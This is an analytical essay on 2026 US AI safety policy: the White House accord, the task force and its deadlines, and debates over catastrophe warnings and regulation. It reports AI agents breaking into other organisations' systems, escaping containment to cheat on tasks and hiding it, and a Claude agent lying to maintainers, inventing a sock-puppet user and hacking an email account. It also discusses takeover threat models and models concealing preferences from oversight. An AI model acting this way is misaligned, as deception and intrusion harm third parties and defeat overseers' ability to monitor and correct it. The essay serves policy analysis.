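Trump could act without the schedule. On September 29, three weeks after the resignation, he hosted the heads of the largest AI companies for lunch, with Speaker Johnson also present, and then answered questions in the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives lined up behind him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20 in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and some 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development down. The poll has no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether Coxon changed anyone's mind, but it does show the public opinion Trump faced five weeks before the midterms.

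The document he announced is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence." The word "superintelligence" ordinarily refers to AI that does not exist yet, which Sanders wants to ban, but federal documents may now use the term for existing systems such as chatbots.

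Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon are missing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
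- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Suppose a model in a test gets onto the internet and logs in to another firm's server. The controls should detect it, the internal team should make sure somebody closes the gap, the auditor should ask why the gap existed, and the directors should hear about it. In accounting, however, the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. The accord has nothing comparable, and none of its four layers reports to the government or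 the public.

The accord does go further than earlier federal policy in one respect. It asks companies to monitor alignment while they are still training a model. Neither CAISI's 2025 instructions nor the June 2026 testing benchmark had covered models that evade human control. Officials had therefore returned to the risk of losing control of AI, at least in the limited form of software that breaks into systems it should not enter. Mascellino traces the accord's wording to a run of disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models had entered other organizations' systems. Those incidents explain the text better than Coxon's resignation does, although the resignation may have made the White House hurry.

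Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and said it was morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text says that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

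The strongest argument for the accord is its speed. Three weeks after the alarm, six rival companies had agreed in writing to outside audits, which no bill had achieved in more than three years. The promise is also public, so reporters and investors can cite it if a company breaks it. But the companies that sign can choose their own auditors, and a developer that wants to take more risks can decline to sign. Biden's 2023 order asked for less in some ways, since it placed no requirements on company boards, but it required companies to give their test results to the government.

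### From the task force to the December deadlines

Trump had said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Ferguson's presence could matter because his agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can sometimes count as deception.

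An incident involving an Anthropic model prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 13 that, according to a State Department spokesman, the model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force adopted its charter two days later (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told the laboratories to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This filled part of the gap in the accord, which had kept bad news inside the company. No statute required the laboratories to comply, but they had seen in June what the government could do to Anthropic with export controls.

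The accord had set no dates, but the task force and the six signatories agreed on some when they met on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

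The steps are in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee has the same deadline as the standards, so it could be reviewing compliance with rules that are a few days old. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies write their own standards. A company could therefore meet every deadline without anyone outside having established that its models are safe. Still, the dates make failure easier to see, since on January 1 anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor.

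### Attention after September

Whether attention lasted is harder to establish than what the government did. A count of this autumn's entries in the *Congressional Record* would be misleading because the House was in recess for most of the period from mid-September to early November. Mentions of AI in House speeches would have fallen even if members had stayed just as interested in it. A post seen tens of millions of times in a day produces a spike in web searches that no issue could sustain, so a drop from the September peak is very weak evidence that interest faded. It is more useful to compare November with August, before the spike.

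The events of the autumn support a more modest conclusion, that the subject did not disappear. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, and he called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8, exactly a month after Coxon quit, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies.

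But the subject changed. In September members of Congress were asking whether AI would kill everyone. By mid-October the task force was dealing with visa applications, and in December it was discussing auditors and board meetings. The White House also used the December meeting to say that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Downs would have recognized this stage, in which an institution created during the alarm keeps working on a smaller version of the problem.

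On November 24, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which could have revived the original fear. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

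The employees' accounts are in some ways stronger evidence of danger than Coxon's post, because they described systems that their companies had already built and tested, while he predicted what future systems might do. But the employees spoke anonymously about models that no outsider can examine, and none of them had given up a job and shares to speak. The task force set its deadlines nine days later, but this is weak evidence that the new warning had influenced the White House, since the deadlines carry out a promise from September and apply no special rule to unreleased models.

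## The case for arguing openly from catastrophe

In 2024, two years before the White House settled on auditors and board committees, staff at MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, worried that politicians would turn any law meant to prevent human extinction into "ineffective compromises." They decided to tell policymakers bluntly that smarter-than-human AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including the policymakers' own children (MIRI, 2024).

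Few people go as far as MIRI, but many share its reasoning. They believe that the danger is real and may be only a few years off, and that companies in a race cannot remove it on their own, so governments need to set binding national or international rules. They argue that powerful people would lose a great deal under such rules and that politicians will not impose them without knowing the real reason, so advocates who talk about milder dangers will get weaker laws.

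### Why they think the danger is near

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for loss of control step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas learned when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Whatever goal an AI system has, things such as staying switched on and acquiring resources will probably help it reach that goal. If it can improve itself, it may soon become far more intelligent than the people in charge of it. When they notice it isn't doing what they meant and try to correct it, it will have a reason to resist and the ability to win. The argument needs every step, and rapid self-improvement is probably the step most open to dispute.

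Until recently, advocates had little besides this kind of reasoning. By September 2026 they could also point to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* said that the agents had broken out to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it.

Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the starkest warning of the autumn when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9. He said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would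 die. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

His reason was that companies train models by rewarding high scores, which is not the same as rewarding helpfulness, and models are learning to game the scoring. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his main example, a test of Anthropic's Claude by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers got in the way, the agent lied to them, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for it, and hacked a maintainer's email. The episode is good evidence that a model will deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to run the world. Still, a system that pursues only a high score does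 have a reason to seek control over the people who assign it.

A week later, speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. The two forecasts are consistent, since a steady risk of about 21 percent a year adds up to an even chance over three years. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that Christiano had changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are strong evidence that AI is quickly becoming more capable, but little evidence of how it will use its abilities.

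### Why they want binding rules

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shortly before Jacob Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. On this account, replacing the executives with more careful people would not help much, because they would face the same competitors. A rule that binds all the companies at once would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

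The same reasoning applies between countries, which is why many advocates want a treaty as well as an act of Congress. In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Bengio often recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He tells the story as a warning, but it is also evidence that such a treaty would be hard to get.

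### What the different camps ask for

MIRI wants the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to install an "off-switch," by which it means international controls on computing power that would let governments stop dangerous development anywhere. This is much broader than the kill switch in Lieu and Moran's bill. MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. It thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, but it wants people to know how to do so safely first.

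PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, also wants a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general systems. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a narrower prohibition, on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because the statement did not cover existing chatbots, people as different as Hinton and Steve Bannon could sign it. But developers can't be sure in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a ban would need to set a limit somewhere short of superintelligence, and the signatories did not have to agree on where.

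Christiano asks for something even more limited. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least a few months and possibly six to 12. He fears that if an American company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. This gives people who worry mainly about China a reason to support a pause, although Christiano admits few people share his view.

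The Center for AI Safety and its allies mostly ask for mandatory tests and audits. The center's political arm sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. MIT AI Alignment, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants mandatory external safety measures and supports its case by demonstrating a model that conceals its preferences when it detects human oversight. These groups also discuss superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents a paper by its director, Dan Hendrycks, and two technology executives that treats superintelligence as a matter of national security. A group can therefore be candid about the danger and still make a moderate request. How moderate a testing law is depends on what happens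 to a model that fails. If the developer may not release it or train a stronger one, the law amounts to a pause that takes effect only when there is evidence of danger.

On October 8, Bengio bypassed the government and appealed directly to AI researchers in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected both the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to get there first, because he thought none of them was ready to build such a system safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking for regulation.

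A mass departure could slow the companies down, since few people can do this work. It could also leave them with only the researchers who worry least. Much of what the public learned in September came from people who still worked at Anthropic, and Bengio concedes that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. He has a stake in where departing researchers go, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build safe AI. He wrote that it and similar groups lack "time, and people like you." His stake does not make him wrong, and LawZero gives researchers who leave somewhere to continue the work.

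### The argument from candour

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI company Conjecture, complained in 2023 that too many people in AI safety thought stopping progress would be best but was infeasible, and so asked for something feasible and kept quiet about beliefs that might make others take them less seriously. Leahy and Alfour urged them to stop hiding what they believed.

Their objection is partly moral and partly practical. People who discover that a group has hidden its main concern will wonder what else it is hiding. OliviaJ points out in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that the silence also makes it harder for everyone else to be honest, because the few who speak openly look like cranks. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the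 field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. But OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington, had become more sympathetic to people who work with government and thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words for what they do. Starting a meeting with a concern the other person shares is different from concealing a belief.

Policies that advocates justify on grounds other than catastrophe are also easy to trade away. Officials who justify safety tests as protection against hackers have no reason to keep a test for deception. When the Commerce Department issued a new list of risks in 2025, it kept cyberattacks and dropped models that evade human control. Advocates who make mild requests may still be called extremists. Opponents dismissed even the voluntary testing order of May 2026 as something "doomers" wanted.

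The most detailed dispute is about SB 1047. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the institute's president, recalls advising the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to demand strong, enforceable rules. The legislature weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived, but Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He noticed that Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as helping China or the largest companies, and evidently did not see it as a defense against extinction. He thought this was because listeners find it "fishy" when people say that everyone is going to die but ask only for annual reports.

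Soares admits that the evidence fits both readings. What Cruz and Vance said is also weak evidence, because neither had a vote in Sacramento. A year after the veto, California enacted a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its passage equally supports the drafter's view of what could pass and Soares's view that moderate requests produce moderate laws.

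The effect of blunt warnings on politicians is easier to check, at least in Britain. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Alfour reports that the advocacy group ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them had backed its campaign for binding rules against extinction from superintelligence. Experts had told him that politicians would not listen to such warnings, and he seems to have proved them wrong. But one reader counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about 5 percent of the chamber. The reader looked up five of them and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

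Soares's evidence from Washington has a similar weakness. At one dinner, the boldest thing his companions would tell an elected official was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Yet none of the members of Congress who had privately praised Soares's book would endorse it in public. They already knew the real reason for concern and still did not act on it, so candour may be necessary for strong laws but is not sufficient.

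### The trouble with deadlines

Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, and Christiano of three years. A date makes a warning urgent, but it also lets opponents mock the warning if the date passes and the prediction fails. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, and opponents of environmental rules still cite him. If there has been no takeover by November 2029, Christiano can expect the same treatment, and so can people who gave warnings without a date.

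Some of the damage to credibility comes well before any predicted deadline passes. The senior Democrat who told Solender that Coxon was wrong added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker had heard such claims before and had learned to discount the people who made them.

A year without a catastrophe should change few minds. Suppose a senator gives equal weight to Christiano's 10 percent for the coming year and a skeptic's 1 percent. If nothing happens, the skeptic had given that outcome a 99 percent chance and Christiano 90 percent, so the senator should now favor the skeptic by only about 52 to 48. After three such years, a senator who had given equal weight to Christiano's 50 percent and a skeptic's 3 percent should favor the skeptic by about 66 to 34. But Christiano's 50 percent assumes development at full speed, so if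 governments slow it down, the forecast has not failed. Few voters will remember that condition, and a prevented catastrophe would look much like a false alarm. Many people still think the Year 2000 computer bug was a hoax, partly because programmers spent years fixing it.

Leaving out the date creates a different problem. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one reader called it a "cop-out" to say that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way. Another replied that scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. That is true, but climate scientists can check their models against a long record of measurements, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Distant dates are also of little use to a legislator. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting,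 which found that accuracy decays rapidly with distance and that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. Christiano's three years are at least near enough for a forecast to be informative.

Advocates reply that waiting for certainty means acting too late. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of them, summarizes their view that a superintelligence would respond too quickly and cleverly for anyone to beat it, so prevention has to come first. MIRI likewise thinks nobody can demonstrate the most worrying abilities until it is too late. The reply is sound if they are right about the danger, but the same reasoning would justify drastic action against any sufficiently terrible danger, however unlikely, so advocates still need evidence that this one is likely.

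Advocates could avoid much of the problem by predicting warning signs instead of dates. They could name the behavior they expect before a takeover, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or hiding its abilities from testers, and say what government should do when it appears. Researchers had long predicted behavior like agents escaping containment and lying about it, and the accord's rules on monitoring followed within weeks of such incidents. A law with such triggers would not depend on anyone being right about 2029, though it would fail if the first clear sign came too late to act on.

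## The case technology leaders make against regulation

On June 6, 2023, a week after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk, the investor Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word reply, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). Andreessen credits human intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and he expects AI to multiply that intelligence. He would let large companies, startups and makers of open models all build as fast as they can.

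David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, brought similar views into the White House. He still chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). After Coxon's resignation, he said of the alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and he blamed it on advocacy campaigns and media coverage (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'*).

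Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun, who both work in AI, also criticize extinction warnings. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that train most frontier models. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025 and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

These men do not agree on everything, but between them they make five arguments against regulation: delaying AI causes deaths, China would gain from the delay, nobody can test a prediction of extinction, licensing protects large companies, and existing law covers real harms.

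### Delay costs lives

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Andreessen published a second essay in October 2023, eight days before he was due at one of Schumer's Senate forums. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder." His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public loses roughly 50 times as much as the company when a rule delays a useful product.

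Andreessen's best precedent is nuclear power. He blames its decline on the precautionary principle, the idea that government should restrict a possibly dangerous activity without waiting for proof of the danger. The principle came out of West German environmental policy, not, as he claims, out of an effort to stop nuclear power. But caution about reactors did kill people. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because power companies burned more coal. Nobody holds regulators responsible for deaths like these, so they have little reason to count them.

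Fortune (2023) raised two objections. It asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and it asked about the lives AI might end. The first objection is weaker now, because general-purpose models also do scientific work, and limiting them would slow some research that everybody wants. The second is still a good one, as a rough calculation shows.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a one-year pause delayed an AI-designed treatment that would have saved a tenth of them, a million more people would die. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Hubinger puts the danger at over 10 percent, so for him a pause would need to remove only a small part of it. Andreessen thinks there is practically no danger to remove. He could add that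 a pause might not make anyone safer, perhaps because less careful developers would use the year to catch up. But he cannot settle the question by counting the lives lost to delay unless he also shows that the extinction claim deserves almost no weight.

### China will lead if America slows

Andreessen's 2023 essay calls Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its population and will export it along with its telephone networks and loans. He proposes the policy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, "We win, they lose." In January 2026, while still in office, Sacks warned that America could lose the race because of pessimism, according to Fortune (2026). By June he put the American lead at only six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.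 With a lead that short, a delay that would hardly matter in another industry could decide which country is ahead.

The China argument is fairly weak against a short test and much stronger against a halt. The draft order that Trump refused to sign in May called for 90 days of testing, which is between a third and a half of the lead Sacks described. But the tests would have delayed the release of a finished model, and during that time its developer could have trained the next one and used the finished one in its own research. If a company waited 90 days with every model, each release would be 90 days late, but the delays would not add up. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies did not, the whole lead would be gone, which is why MIRI wants the major powers to stop together.

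Sacks would reply that tests do not stay short or voluntary, which was reportedly his objection to the May draft. The summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI give his argument some support, since they came within weeks of an order that made testing optional.

The China argument is also hard to reconcile with selling chips to China. Huang has lobbied for years to allow these sales, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Huang argues that Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. He may be right in the long run, but anyone who believes that nine months could decide the contest, and that a 90-day test is too dangerous, should be very reluctant to sell China the chips it is short of.

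### Nobody can test a prediction of extinction

Andreessen asks people who predict extinction from AI, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone could tell that the danger zone was near. He thinks the idea is a category error. He argues that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, because it is code that people write, own and control, not an animal that evolved to fight for survival.

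LeCun makes a more careful version of the argument. He expects machines to surpass people eventually but doubts language models will get there, because he thinks they lack a grasp of the physical world, lasting memory and real planning. He also thinks the desire to dominate comes from evolution and social life, not from intelligence alone. In his view, engineers would choose what the machine is for and build in limits. He has compared early demands for AI safety rules to demands for safe jet engines before anyone had built a jet.

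Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals is easier to test than he suggests, and it has held up poorly. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen promises AI tutors of infinite compassion in one passage and insists in another that AI is only math and code. More importantly, the Claude agent that lied to software maintainers and invented a user to vouch for itself acted as though it had a goal, whether or not it wanted anything the way an animal does. The episode is weaker evidence against LeCun's view, because people had given the agent its task and nothing showed it seeking power for its own sake.

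No experiment can directly test whether AI would cause human extinction, but researchers can test steps that might lead to it, such as whether models deceive their testers or resist correction. Some of those results support the pessimists. They do not establish that the last steps would follow, and Andreessen can fairly ask what observation would persuade his opponents that those steps won't.

On August 9, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) confirms the date, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with approval. According to Sacks, the pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking each other, and their models performed about equally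 well and were starting to specialize. Models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. He added that the race was dynamic and "this could change."

Part of this still looked right at the end of 2026, since no company had left the others behind and OpenAI and Anthropic were still trading the lead. The rest was soon out of date. Models found thousands of serious software flaws and produced hundreds of mathematical results. During the summer's break-ins, agents left each other notes and divided up the work. Even though people had chosen the overall task, it is hard to describe this as zero ability to set objectives.

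The self-improvement that Sacks thought had failed to appear was also becoming visible. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a report suggesting that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. They wrote that AI had yet to train a more powerful successor by itself, but that this could happen by the next summer.

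Even in 2025, the post refuted only one version of the danger. If several companies have equally capable models, none of them can take over the world alone, and Sacks was right to welcome that. But people can lose control of a system even if it has rivals. Benton's argument that competition makes every company spend too little on safety applies more strongly when the race is close. Models were overtaking each other in August 2025, which showed that no runaway had started by then, but Sacks's opening sentence claimed more than that.

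### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, gave the capture argument its best-known form in 1983. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a reason they could state in public. Bootleggers liked the bans too, since legal sellers had to close for the day and customers came to them instead. They could not say so at a hearing, but they could quietly support politicians who voted for the bans, so a politician could please both groups with one vote.

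Andreessen goes further and argues that the bootleggers win, because they are cynical and know what they want from the rule, while the Baptists are naive. In AI, the Baptists are people who expect extinction, and he grants that they are sincere. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if government licensed a few companies and kept out startups and open models. Sam Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency three weeks before the essay appeared.

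Licensing could plausibly hurt startups more than large companies. Suppose a license costs $20 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a tenth of a percent of it, but a startup that has raised $40 million would spend half its money before it sold anything. If a license also makes developers responsible for what users do, developers of open models have no way to comply, because anyone can download and alter their models. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open models. Sacks wrote in 2025 that open models offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost, so a rule that removed them would raise prices for many customers.

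Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as evidence that bootleggers win. Congress passed it to control banks that were too big to fail, and those banks then grew much larger. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because JPMorgan and Bank of America had already grown enormously by buying failing rivals in 2008, and large banks lobbied against much of the law.

The history of AI bills is a more direct test of the theory. If it is right, the largest developers should support the bills and their smaller competitors should oppose them.

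| Measure | Developers it covered | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Those that spend over $100 million training a model | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm |
| California's SB 53 (2025, enacted) | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Anthropic | Trade groups that include large technology companies |
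| Trump's draft testing order (May 2026, unsigned) | Volunteers with the most advanced models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Sacks and, reportedly, Zuckerberg and Musk, though Musk denied it |

In California, most of the largest companies joined startup investors in opposing SB 1047. Altman was the most obvious bootlegger of 2023, but OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, and in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The 2026 order fits the bootlegger theory better, since two of the leading developers backed it, but it was voluntary and kept nobody out of the market.

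Anthropic is the one company that repeatedly supports regulation. A modified theory could explain this, because a company that already does what a law requires gains when its rivals have to pay to comply too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all publishing safety plans before SB 53 required them, but OpenAI and Google did not campaign for the bill.

Sacks made the charge against Anthropic directly in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs its policy work, had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear," in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). On October 14, Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the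 startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the charge and aligned himself with Vice President Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in SB 53. The law does contain this exemption, but some lighter duties apply to any developer whose model passes its computing threshold.

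The second half of Sacks's accusation is an exaggeration. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects such as fake sexual images and automated hiring, and most were unrelated to Anthropic's concerns. The first half is about Anthropic's motive, which is difficult to settle because the company could have supported SB 53 whether or not its fear was sincere.

Sacks made a stronger argument a year later, on November 30, 2026, when he objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations after Amodei had appealed for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 100 times as much, so the rule would burden small developers and favor rich ones. A rough estimate supports him. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and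 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, while one of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion. A startup could reach the threshold after one good round of fundraising. The burden would depend on what the rule required, and Congress could answer the objection by raising the threshold or exempting companies with low revenue.

The capture argument also applies to people who want fewer rules. Andreessen says anyone paid to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger, but he invests in AI companies and would lose money if regulation slowed them. Tech Policy Press found it comical that he listed regulatory capture among his enemies while his firm was preparing to fund candidates who would help its investments. By his own standard, sincere libertarians are the Baptists of deregulation and his firm is one of its bootleggers. His financial interest does not make his arguments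 wrong, but it does mean that financial motives cannot settle which side is right.

### Existing law already covers real harms

Andreessen accepts one danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things. But he points out that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and says he has not heard of a harmful use that isn't. He wants government to enforce those laws and use AI for defense. Sacks relies more on product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a defective product. He argues that liability and market pressure already give companies enough reason to be careful, so an approval process is unnecessary. Both men want the law to punish harm when it happens, which spares harmless developers and does not require officials to guess which models are dangerous.

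Europe has adopted a strict version of the liability rule. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, Europe will treat standalone software as a product, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, so anyone who wants to rely on liability in the United States may need a new law.

Lawsuits can also recover only so much, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at about $13 million. At that price, everything Anthropic owns would cover roughly 100,000 deaths, and its shareholders would lose no more in a disaster that killed 100 million. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized accidents, but insurers limit their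 coverage for the worst ones. That is why private companies would not build nuclear reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

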